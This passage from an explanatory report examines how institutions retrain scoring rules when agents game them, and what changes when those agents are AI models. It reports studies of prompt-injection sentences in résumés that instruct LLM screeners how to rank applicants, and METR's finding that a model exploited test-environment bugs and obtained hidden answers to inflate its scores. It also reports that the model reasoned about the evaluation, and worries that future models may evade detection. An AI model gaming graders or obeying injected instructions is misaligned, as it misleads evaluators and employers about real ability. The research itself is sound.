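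Small steps have another benefit, however, which is that they average out random errors in the data. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) analyzes this trade-off for gradient methods, including cases where the data depend on the institution's own decisions. The table shows it for the weight example with k = 3. The stable point falls by 0.01 per round, and the institution measures the proxy's value with a typical random error of 0.2:

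| Step η | Lag | Typical random error in the weight | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The best of these steps is 0.1. The best step is larger when drift is faster and smaller when the data are noisier. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* finds that when drift is small relative to noise, starting with large steps and shrinking them geometrically to a floor, called the critical step size, is much more efficient than the usual advice of keeping the step constant. If the steps shrank to zero, the institution would eventually fall behind the drift.

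### Three ways to lose the race

Suppose now that gaming gets better with every release, so that k rises by 1 each time, from 3 to 19. Three institutions start at the stable weight of 0.25 and keep their weights between 0 and 1. They differ only in their step η:

| k | Stable weight | η = 0.02 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.245 | 0.225 | 0.188 |
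| 9 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.113 | 0.104 |
| 13 | 0.071 | 0.121 | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 16 | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.061 | 0.190 |
| 17 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.054 | 0.250 |
| 19 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0 |

**Cycling.** The institution with the largest step, 0.25, does best at first. Its step is ideal at k = 3, where one update removes the whole error. But a step is stable only below 2/(1 + k), so 0.25 stops being stable at k = 7. The errors are so small by then that they take several rounds to grow. At k = 13 the weight is still within 0.005 of the stable point, but three releases later it is more than three times the stable value. After that it alternates between 0 and 0.25. An institution that judged its method by how close the weight had stayed to the stable point would have had little warning.

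The institution with a step of 0.02 never cycles, but it reacts too slowly and trails the gaming. At k = 9 its weight is 0.19, almost twice the stable weight. Gaming at that weight has pushed the proxy's measured value down to −0.71, so a high proxy score is now evidence of low quality, but the institution still rewards it.

With a step size of 0.1, the institution ends within 0.002 of the stable point. But the stable weight equals the proxy's measured value, and both have fallen to 0.05, one twentieth of the proxy's value before anyone gamed it. No other step size would have preserved more of that value at a stable point.

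The two steadier institutions lag less towards the end because the stable point has little room left to fall. It falls by 0.05 when k goes from 3 to 4, but by less than 0.003 when k goes from 18 to 19. The metric is therefore easiest to track when it is nearly worthless, so the smaller lag doesn't show that updating is succeeding.

Each failure calls for a different remedy. Smaller update steps stop the cycling, and larger or more frequent ones reduce the trailing. An institution whose metric has lost its value has to raise the cost of gaming or measure something else. Under the quadratic costs used earlier, quadrupling that cost would lower k from 19 to 4.75 and bring the stable weight back up to 0.17.

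### Is a stable point still worth looking for?

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, think institutions should stop looking for an equilibrium. They object that the performative prediction literature treats the effect of predictions on the world as a technical problem to solve, when any model that informs decisions will normally have such effects. They draw on fifteen years of applied machine learning in government, where a model changes decisions, the decisions change the population, and the new data change the model. The staff and rules around the model change too, so what is optimal today may not be optimal by the time the institution finds it.

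They recommend continuous monitoring, with people authorized to revise the model's objectives when circumstances change. They also want institutions to compare a model with current practice instead of a theoretical best. For example, the developers of a system for reducing pretrial incarceration compared it with the rule that court services already used. They argue that a one-time audit before release shows how such a system behaves only at that moment.

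The failure of the fixed-response assumption supports much of this argument. If gaming keeps improving, no rule stays stable, and an institution that stops retraining after it converges will fall behind. But De Unánue and Sobrino don't test whether continual revision leads to better decisions, and they concede that their argument still needs formal models and case studies. All three institutions in the table lose even though they revise their rule at every release. An institution that keeps revising still has to decide how much to change each time and when to give up on the metric.

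Stable points help with those decisions. An institution can refit its rule to current data without releasing the result, and measure the gap between the refitted rule and the deployed one. If agents have fully responded and the gap is zero, more retraining won't help, so if the rule performs badly, the institution needs a different metric or a better-anticipated rule. If the gap is not zero and ρ is below 1, then

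distance to the stable point ≤ gap / (1 − ρ).

The refitted rule is at most ρ times as far from the stable point as the deployed rule, so the gap between the two rules is at least 1 − ρ times the deployed rule's distance from the stable point.

How much to revise depends on how agents respond. In the weight example, the distance from the current weight to the stable point is exactly gap/(1 + k), where the gap is the difference between the current weight and the refitted value. At k = 9, the institution with a step of 0.02 has a weight of 0.19 and a refitted value of −0.71, so the gap is 0.90 and the stable point is 0.09 away. A full refit would overshoot the stable point by 0.81, so the right revision is a tenth of the gap. A gap that keeps the same sign from one release to the next suggests that the institution is trailing the stable point.

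De Unánue and Sobrino accept part of this reply. They combine performative stability with monitoring that detects when the target has moved enough to require a revision. This is their answer to the worry that evaluation might seem to be an endless regress, because deploying a model changes the conditions under which the institution evaluated it. Their answer leaves less disagreement than their criticism suggests, since a stable point can be a useful reference even if the institution never stays at one.

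Using it this way requires an estimate of how agents currently respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues divide every performative prediction problem into two parts, learning about the response map and then optimizing. If gaming keeps improving, the response map keeps changing, so the first part has to continue indefinitely.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies an institution that trains a model on a sample of people who react to its predictions, then applies the model to a whole population that also reacts. Retraining on the changed sample weakens the guarantee on the model's error, and the guarantee is strongest for the model fitted before anyone reacted. But the institution also learns from each round of retraining how many people changed their data, which helps it predict how the population will react.

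Their illustration uses records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature. The resulting guarantee is that, with 95% probability, the model's logistic loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most about 0.3. For comparison, forecasting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69. About 0.29 of the 0.3 comes from the people who changed, and 0.01 from the limited size of the sample. The calculation treats the changes as reactions to a model that assigns job training, but the records contain no predictions, so the example shows how the formula works without testing how people respond to a model.

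Rodemann and colleagues tighten the estimate by averaging the share of people who react over all rounds. That works if the share is constant. If it rises steadily from 2% to 6% over five rounds, the average is 4%, a third below the current 6%. An institution whose agents keep getting better at gaming therefore has to give recent rounds more weight, even though this makes its estimate noisier.

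## What changes when the adapting parties are fast AI agents?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can enter the race in two ways. People can use them as tools, as when a job seeker asks one to rewrite a résumé. An institution can also score AI agents directly. These are programs built on language models that carry out a task over several steps, such as writing and testing code. In both cases AI could change four quantities in the models:

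| Quantity | Possible change | Consequence in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of gaming | Falls, so ε and k rise | Retraining loses its guarantee once ρ reaches 1, and the stable weight a/(1 + k) falls |
| Adaptation rate δ | Approaches 1 between updates | Frequent retraining no longer damps the cycle, and the institution has to lead |
| Foresight | Rises or falls | Agents who look ahead can mislead the institution, which then has to delay using its data |
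| Response from one model generation to the next | Strengthens | The stable point keeps moving, and the institution can trail it by up to Δ/(1 − ρ) |

The last column contains theorems and exact calculations for the weight example. Whether AI agents change the quantities in this way is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is uneven.

### Cheap gaming with a limit

A language model can rewrite a résumé in seconds at almost no cost. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects an automated screener. For each of two job postings, a product manager at DoorDash and a user-experience designer at Google, the researchers compared 50 résumés from people in the matching occupation with 50 from people in other occupations. They told eight language models to improve the wording without adding facts, and used an open-source program to score how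 well each résumé matched the posting.

For the product manager job, rewriting unqualified résumés with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 raised their scores until they were indistinguishable from those of unaltered qualified résumés. Rewriting with cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo made no significant difference on average. A second rewrite by the same model changed little, because the first had already put the text into a standard form.

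AI that makes gaming this easy raises sensitivity only if it also makes it easier to tailor text to a particular rule. The instructions in this experiment named no particular job, so an applicant who followed them would submit the same text under any rule. The data then shift once, when applicants start using the tool, and a single refit can account for the shift.

The small effect of a second rewrite also suggests that this kind of gaming has a limit. Suppose that gaming in the weight example can't push the proxy's measured value below a floor of 0.4, because even perfect wording doesn't change the facts. With a = 1 and k = 3, full refits diverge if gaming has no limit. With the floor, an institution that starts at a weight of 1 measures 0.4, refits to 0.4, and stays there because it measures 0.4 again. With a floor of 0.1, the weight instead alternates between 0.1 and 0.7.

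In general, retraining settles at the floor within two refits if the floor is at least a/(1 + k). Making gaming easier raises k, which lowers this threshold. Retraining can therefore be more stable when gaming is extremely easy but limited than when it is moderately easy, although by then gaming has reduced the proxy's value as far as it can.

The floor is lower for some metrics than for others. A better-worded résumé still lists the same jobs, but a coding agent that finds the answers to a test can pass without any of the skill the test measures.

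### Unequal tools and crowded rankings

Gaming harms accuracy most when some agents are better at it than others, and the résumé experiment found large differences between premium and cheap models. An applicant can also gain from using the same model as the employer. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) had language models polish résumé summaries while keeping every skill, job title and date the same. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own text. This is gaming in the strict sense, because the applicants' qualifications didn't change.

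Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, studied a cruder trick, adding one sentence of self-promotion with no new qualification. Two language models ranked pools of ten artificial résumés for an IT support job. When all ten applicants had the same experience and one added the sentence, that résumé rose by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. A sentence instructing the screener how to rank the applicant raised the résumé by 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini.

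The gain shrank as more applicants used the trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of rounds in which it improved an applicant's rank approached zero once about eight of the ten used it. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because not everyone can move up a ranking. Suppose the résumés are otherwise equal and those with the added sentence always rank above those without it. A single user then gains 4.5 places, rising from an average rank of 5.5 to 1. Eight users share the first eight ranks and gain one place on average, and ten users gain nothing.

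But applicants still have a reason to game when the gain vanishes. In the same calculation, an applicant whose nine competitors all use the trick ranks last without it and 5.5 on average with it, again a difference of 4.5 places. Baxi and colleagues measured how far users rose above their starting rank, but not how much worse a user ranks by abstaining, so we can't tell from their results whether applicants would stop.

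If everybody uses the same trick, the ranking stays roughly the same. The employer is most vulnerable when only some applicants use it and the applicants are otherwise similar. But even in a pool where half of the ten applicants had ten years of experience and half had five, an instruction to the DeepSeek screener moved a less experienced applicant up by 6.5 places. These experiments cover one job, one pool size and two fixed sentences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real hiring.

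### How well AI agents respond to a hidden rule

An agent that wants to respond to a scoring rule has to know what it rewards. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, asked how far language models get without seeing the rule. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and had three OpenAI models advise each person on how to divide effort among features such as education, income and debt. They compared the resulting scores with those of the textbook best response to the rule. The table shows the average increase in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

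| Setting | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The advice sometimes beat the best response because it could spend more effort than the gain was worth.

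Loans are the exception. The best response to the loan rule consisted mostly of adding real estate loans, which raised the score without making repayment more likely. The language models recommended cutting debt and raising income, as an ordinary adviser might, which barely changed the score. Under a more complex model of who repays, however, GPT-5's advice improved true creditworthiness by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the best response. Keeping the rule secret thus led to improvement instead of gaming in this case, but only because the rule rewarded something nobody would guess.

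Agents can also learn a hidden rule from its results. Researchers have studied this with ranking competitions, in which authors repeatedly edit documents to rise in a search engine's results. *CSP* (2025), which describes a simulator for such competitions, reports that students in the earliest controlled ones copied the documents that had ranked highest in previous rounds. *RLRF* (2025) reports that language models prompted with a few examples had already matched human publishers in a single round. Its own agents, which learned by trial and error from the ranker's feedback, outperformed the prompted ones. Training against a score therefore strengthened the response to it, which is the mechanism behind a rising k. These results don't give a value for k, because measuring it would require changing the ranker and seeing how far the documents moved.

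If the institution publishes its rule as code, agents may not need to learn it by trial. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the source code of 239 strategies for a repeated game and asked them to predict whether each program would always cooperate with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Models were less accurate on programs that act partly at random. The programs didn't score anyone, so these results are evidence of how well models read rules but not of whether they can game them.

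### Exploiting the grader

METR, an organization that tests frontier AI models, ran into gaming when it tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

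In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or answers. The result depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

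| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task that it might have solved honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Even the standard figure counts any cheating that METR missed as success.

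The 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures differ by a factor of more than 20 entirely because of how METR classifies the same behavior. The evaluation shows that an agent can find a way to game a grader within a single attempt. It doesn't measure sensitivity, since METR didn't vary the rewards for passing to see how the behavior changed, and it doesn't show the model adapting to METR's updates over several rounds. METR conducted the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

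METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often an AI model cheats. In the standard models, an agent weighs only gain and cost, so an instruction that changes neither can't affect its behavior. If wording does matter, an institution could reduce gaming by changing its instructions instead of the score, but METR doesn't report how large the effect is.

If future models show much less misbehavior, METR would also be concerned that they had learned to evade detection. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because such training would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. In the weight example, this amounts to giving a proxy a weight of zero. The proxy then keeps its full value of a as evidence because agents get no reward for changing it, and the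 institution can still use it to check what the score misses.

### Speed

In the weight example, slow agents stabilize retraining because they close only part of the gap before the next update. AI agents may adapt too fast for this to work. With k = 3, full refits converge only if agents close less than half the gap between refits. If agents close 99% of it in a day, the institution would have to refit at least every 3.6 hours. With weekly refits, each update would multiply the error by almost −3. The institution can still avoid the cycle by moving only a quarter of the way to the refitted weight each time, but it then has to supply all the damping itself.

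The speed of AI agents matters only where they can change the measured feature quickly. AI can rewrite a document or a program in minutes, but it can't shorten the months it takes to build up a repayment record. A laboratory that grades code is therefore more exposed to fast gaming than a lender that looks mostly at past payments. This is an inference from the kinds of features involved, since none of the experiments timed the response to a new rule.

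Existing simulations measure time in rounds. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) ran 30 competitions in which agents built on two language models edited documents over four rounds, alongside one document that never changed. The unchanged document had an average rank of 3.26 when both the search queries and the ranker worked by matching words, and 2.99 when a language model wrote the queries. This suggests that the effect of leaving a document unchanged depends on the rest of the system. But the competitions lasted only four rounds and used a fixed type of ranker, so they don't show how many hours or days agents need to adapt after a rule changes.

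In some models, faster agents don't hurt the institution. In the lending model with two stable outcomes, the outcome that is worse for lenders became more common when lenders adapted faster than applicants, so AI that speeds up applicants could make that outcome rarer.

### Foresight and coordination

AI agents may or may not be farsighted. An agent that handles one task and then stops has no later rounds to protect, so it has no reason to hold back, and the institution can use its data at once. A service that submits thousands of applications looks further ahead, as does a developer whose models face the same benchmark with every release. If such a party values each release at 99% of the one before, the proven remedy is to use only data at least 922 releases old, for a tolerance of 0.01. With daily releases, that is two and a half years. An institution facing agents that are both fast and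 farsighted would need to refit within hours to prevent cycles, but wait years to prevent deception. The only obvious compromise is to make small updates based on old data.

The experimental evidence on foresight is thin. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round games in which each player gains by betraying the others, but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents knew the number of rounds and betrayed more often near the end, as a player who cooperates only for the sake of later rounds would. But the models may instead have learned this pattern from their training data, which contain many descriptions of such games.

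In the experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds after reading their opponents' code. Only agents instructed to deceive used feints, and they didn't do substantially better than their opponents. The experiments didn't test whether an agent would give up a gain today to keep a scoring rule lenient, which is the behavior that would worry an institution most.

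Agents also need coordination to benefit from leading. Even when millions of people use the same model, each copy works for its own user, so they are not a single player. Cohen and colleagues found that the newer premium models made résumés more alike, but similar behavior without joint restraint would still leave every applicant using the whole budget for gaming, as in the regression example.

### Does the response strengthen with each generation?

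If the cost of gaming halves with each generation of models, k doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, and the stable weight falls from 0.83 to 0.71, 0.56 and 0.38. Full refits converge for the first three generations but diverge at the fourth. An institution could therefore retrain successfully for years, then find that retraining no longer converges after one new model.

Several results support the assumption that newer models game better. The newer premium models raised résumé scores more than the older cheap ones, and METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any earlier public model. But in the five settings of Xie and colleagues, GPT-5 raised scores more than GPT-4o in hiring and law school but less in the other three, and the newer GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o in hiring. None of the three models was given the rule, so we can infer little from these results about how well they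 would exploit a rule they knew.

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, tested ten freely downloadable models in five games, with 300 repetitions of each pairing. Model size explained only about 14% of the variation in payoffs (a correlation of 0.37). The smallest Granite model, with 3 billion parameters, scored highest on average in three of the five games, though only narrowly, and a Llama model with 70 billion was best in a fourth. Size isn't the same as generation, and these models were far smaller than today's leading ones. Still, an institution shouldn't assume that k rises smoothly with general ability. It may stay flat for several releases, then jump when a model learns a trick that matters for one metric.

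### What fast agents offer the institution

An institution that faces fast agents also sees their full reaction before its next update, which makes their response easier to estimate. Suppose the institution in the weight example, again with a = 1 and k = 3, deploys a weight of 0.2 and measures 0.4, then deploys 0.3 and measures 0.1. The measured value fell by 3 per unit of weight, so the institution can calculate the stable point of 0.25 after two releases. If agents had completed only a fifth of their reaction before the second measurement, the institution would have measured 0.34 and miscalculated the stable point as 0.325.

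Quick reactions also make the better search methods practical. Farina and Perdomo's method for finding a nearly stable mixture of rules needs about 70 releases for ten parameters. This takes 14 months if people need six days to react to each release, but three days if AI agents react within an hour. The institution must also observe outcomes that quickly, which is possible for code that a program can test but not for loans.

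When agents adapt faster than the institution updates, the institution becomes the leader and can aim for the performative optimum, which is better for it than naive retraining. Zrnic and colleagues let only the institution choose its speed, but agents with similar computing power could take that choice away. In the regression example, this would hurt the institution when gaming takes little effort, because its loss is nearly twice as high when it leads as when it follows coordinated agents.

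A laboratory has another advantage over a lender because it can run a model against a draft scoring rule, restart the model from the same state and try another rule, all without releasing anything. METR's evaluation comes close to this, because OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the full chain of thought. These tests are only useful if the model behaves the same way in them as it does later. A laboratory can't take this consistency for granted, because METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

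### AI on the institution's side

Institutions can use language models too. Cohen and colleagues propose a *two-ticket* scheme to counter résumé rewriting, in which the employer has its own model rewrite every résumé and considers both versions. The scheme works because rewriting replaces an applicant's style with the model's, so the employer can give every applicant the polish that some paid for.

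Suppose qualified applicants pass 80% of the time if they use a premium model and 30% if they use none. If the employer's rewrite passes 60% of the time, independently of the first version, and an applicant needs only one version to pass, the chances rise to 92% and 72%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 20, and a second such rewrite would reduce it to 8. Cohen and colleagues prove that differences between groups disappear as the number of rewrites grows, and they report better fairness and accuracy in a test on real résumés.

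The proof assumes that the employer sets its threshold so that no unqualified applicant passes. Otherwise every extra rewrite would also give unqualified applicants another chance to pass. It also assumes that rewriting doesn't change the facts, so the scheme offers no protection against applicants who use AI to invent experience.

AI screeners also make checking a scoring rule much faster. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) audited four language models as hiring screeners, using 210 résumé variants and 16,800 evaluations, an average of 20 per variant per model. Human recruiters could hardly repeat such a test after every update. However, such an audit covers only cases that somebody thought of in advance, and agents look for others.

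Evidence that AI helps an institution adapt to a changing opponent is weaker. Mammadli and colleagues also tested methods for choosing which language model to play each round of a game. Methods designed for shifting opponents did no better than a simple bandit algorithm that assumes nothing changes, which did worse than the best single model. A selector that relied on a language model's own reflections scored lowest overall against fixed opponents. Each selector had only one run of 300 rounds per setting because longer tests were too expensive.

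An institution's own use of AI can also create new ways to game it. A screener built on a language model may favor text from the same model, and it may follow instructions an applicant puts in a résumé. A simpler scoring program has neither weakness. An employer that replaces its screener with a newer language model to stop old tricks therefore has to test the new one for both.

### Has anyone measured sensitivity or speed?

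There appears to be no published estimate of ε or δ for AI agents. The résumé experiments and METR's evaluation measured how much gaming occurred under a fixed scoring rule, but sensitivity is how much the data change when the rule changes. The ranking competitions ran for several rounds, but the rounds have no fixed duration.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats estimating the sensitivity from data as a key step towards valid confidence regions, which are ranges that contain the true parameters with a chosen probability. Its settings include self-evolving language models, where a deployed model shapes the data that its developers use to train the next version. Errors carry over in such a loop because a wrong estimate changes the rule, which then changes the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results on retraining language models that resemble the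 theory's stability results, but checking the usual convergence condition for AI agents requires measuring their sensitivity.

A laboratory could use existing tools to make rough measurements of a coding agent's sensitivity and speed. To measure sensitivity, it could run the same agent under two graders, one that gives automatic tests 20% of the score and another that gives them 40%. If the share of runs that game the tests rises from 5% to 11%, the sensitivity is at least 0.06/0.2 = 0.3 on that scale. To measure speed, the laboratory could switch from the first grader to the second and let the agent keep notes between attempts. If the share goes from 5% to 8% after one attempt and 9.5% after two, the agent closes half of the remaining gap to 11% each time, so δ is 0.5 per attempt.

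The experiment in Nairobi needed about 16 weeks and more than 1,500 people to measure the costs of gaming. A laboratory could repeat the test on AI agents in days and start every run from the same state, which is impossible with people. The estimate would hold for only one model and one set of instructions, so it would have to be measured again for every new model.
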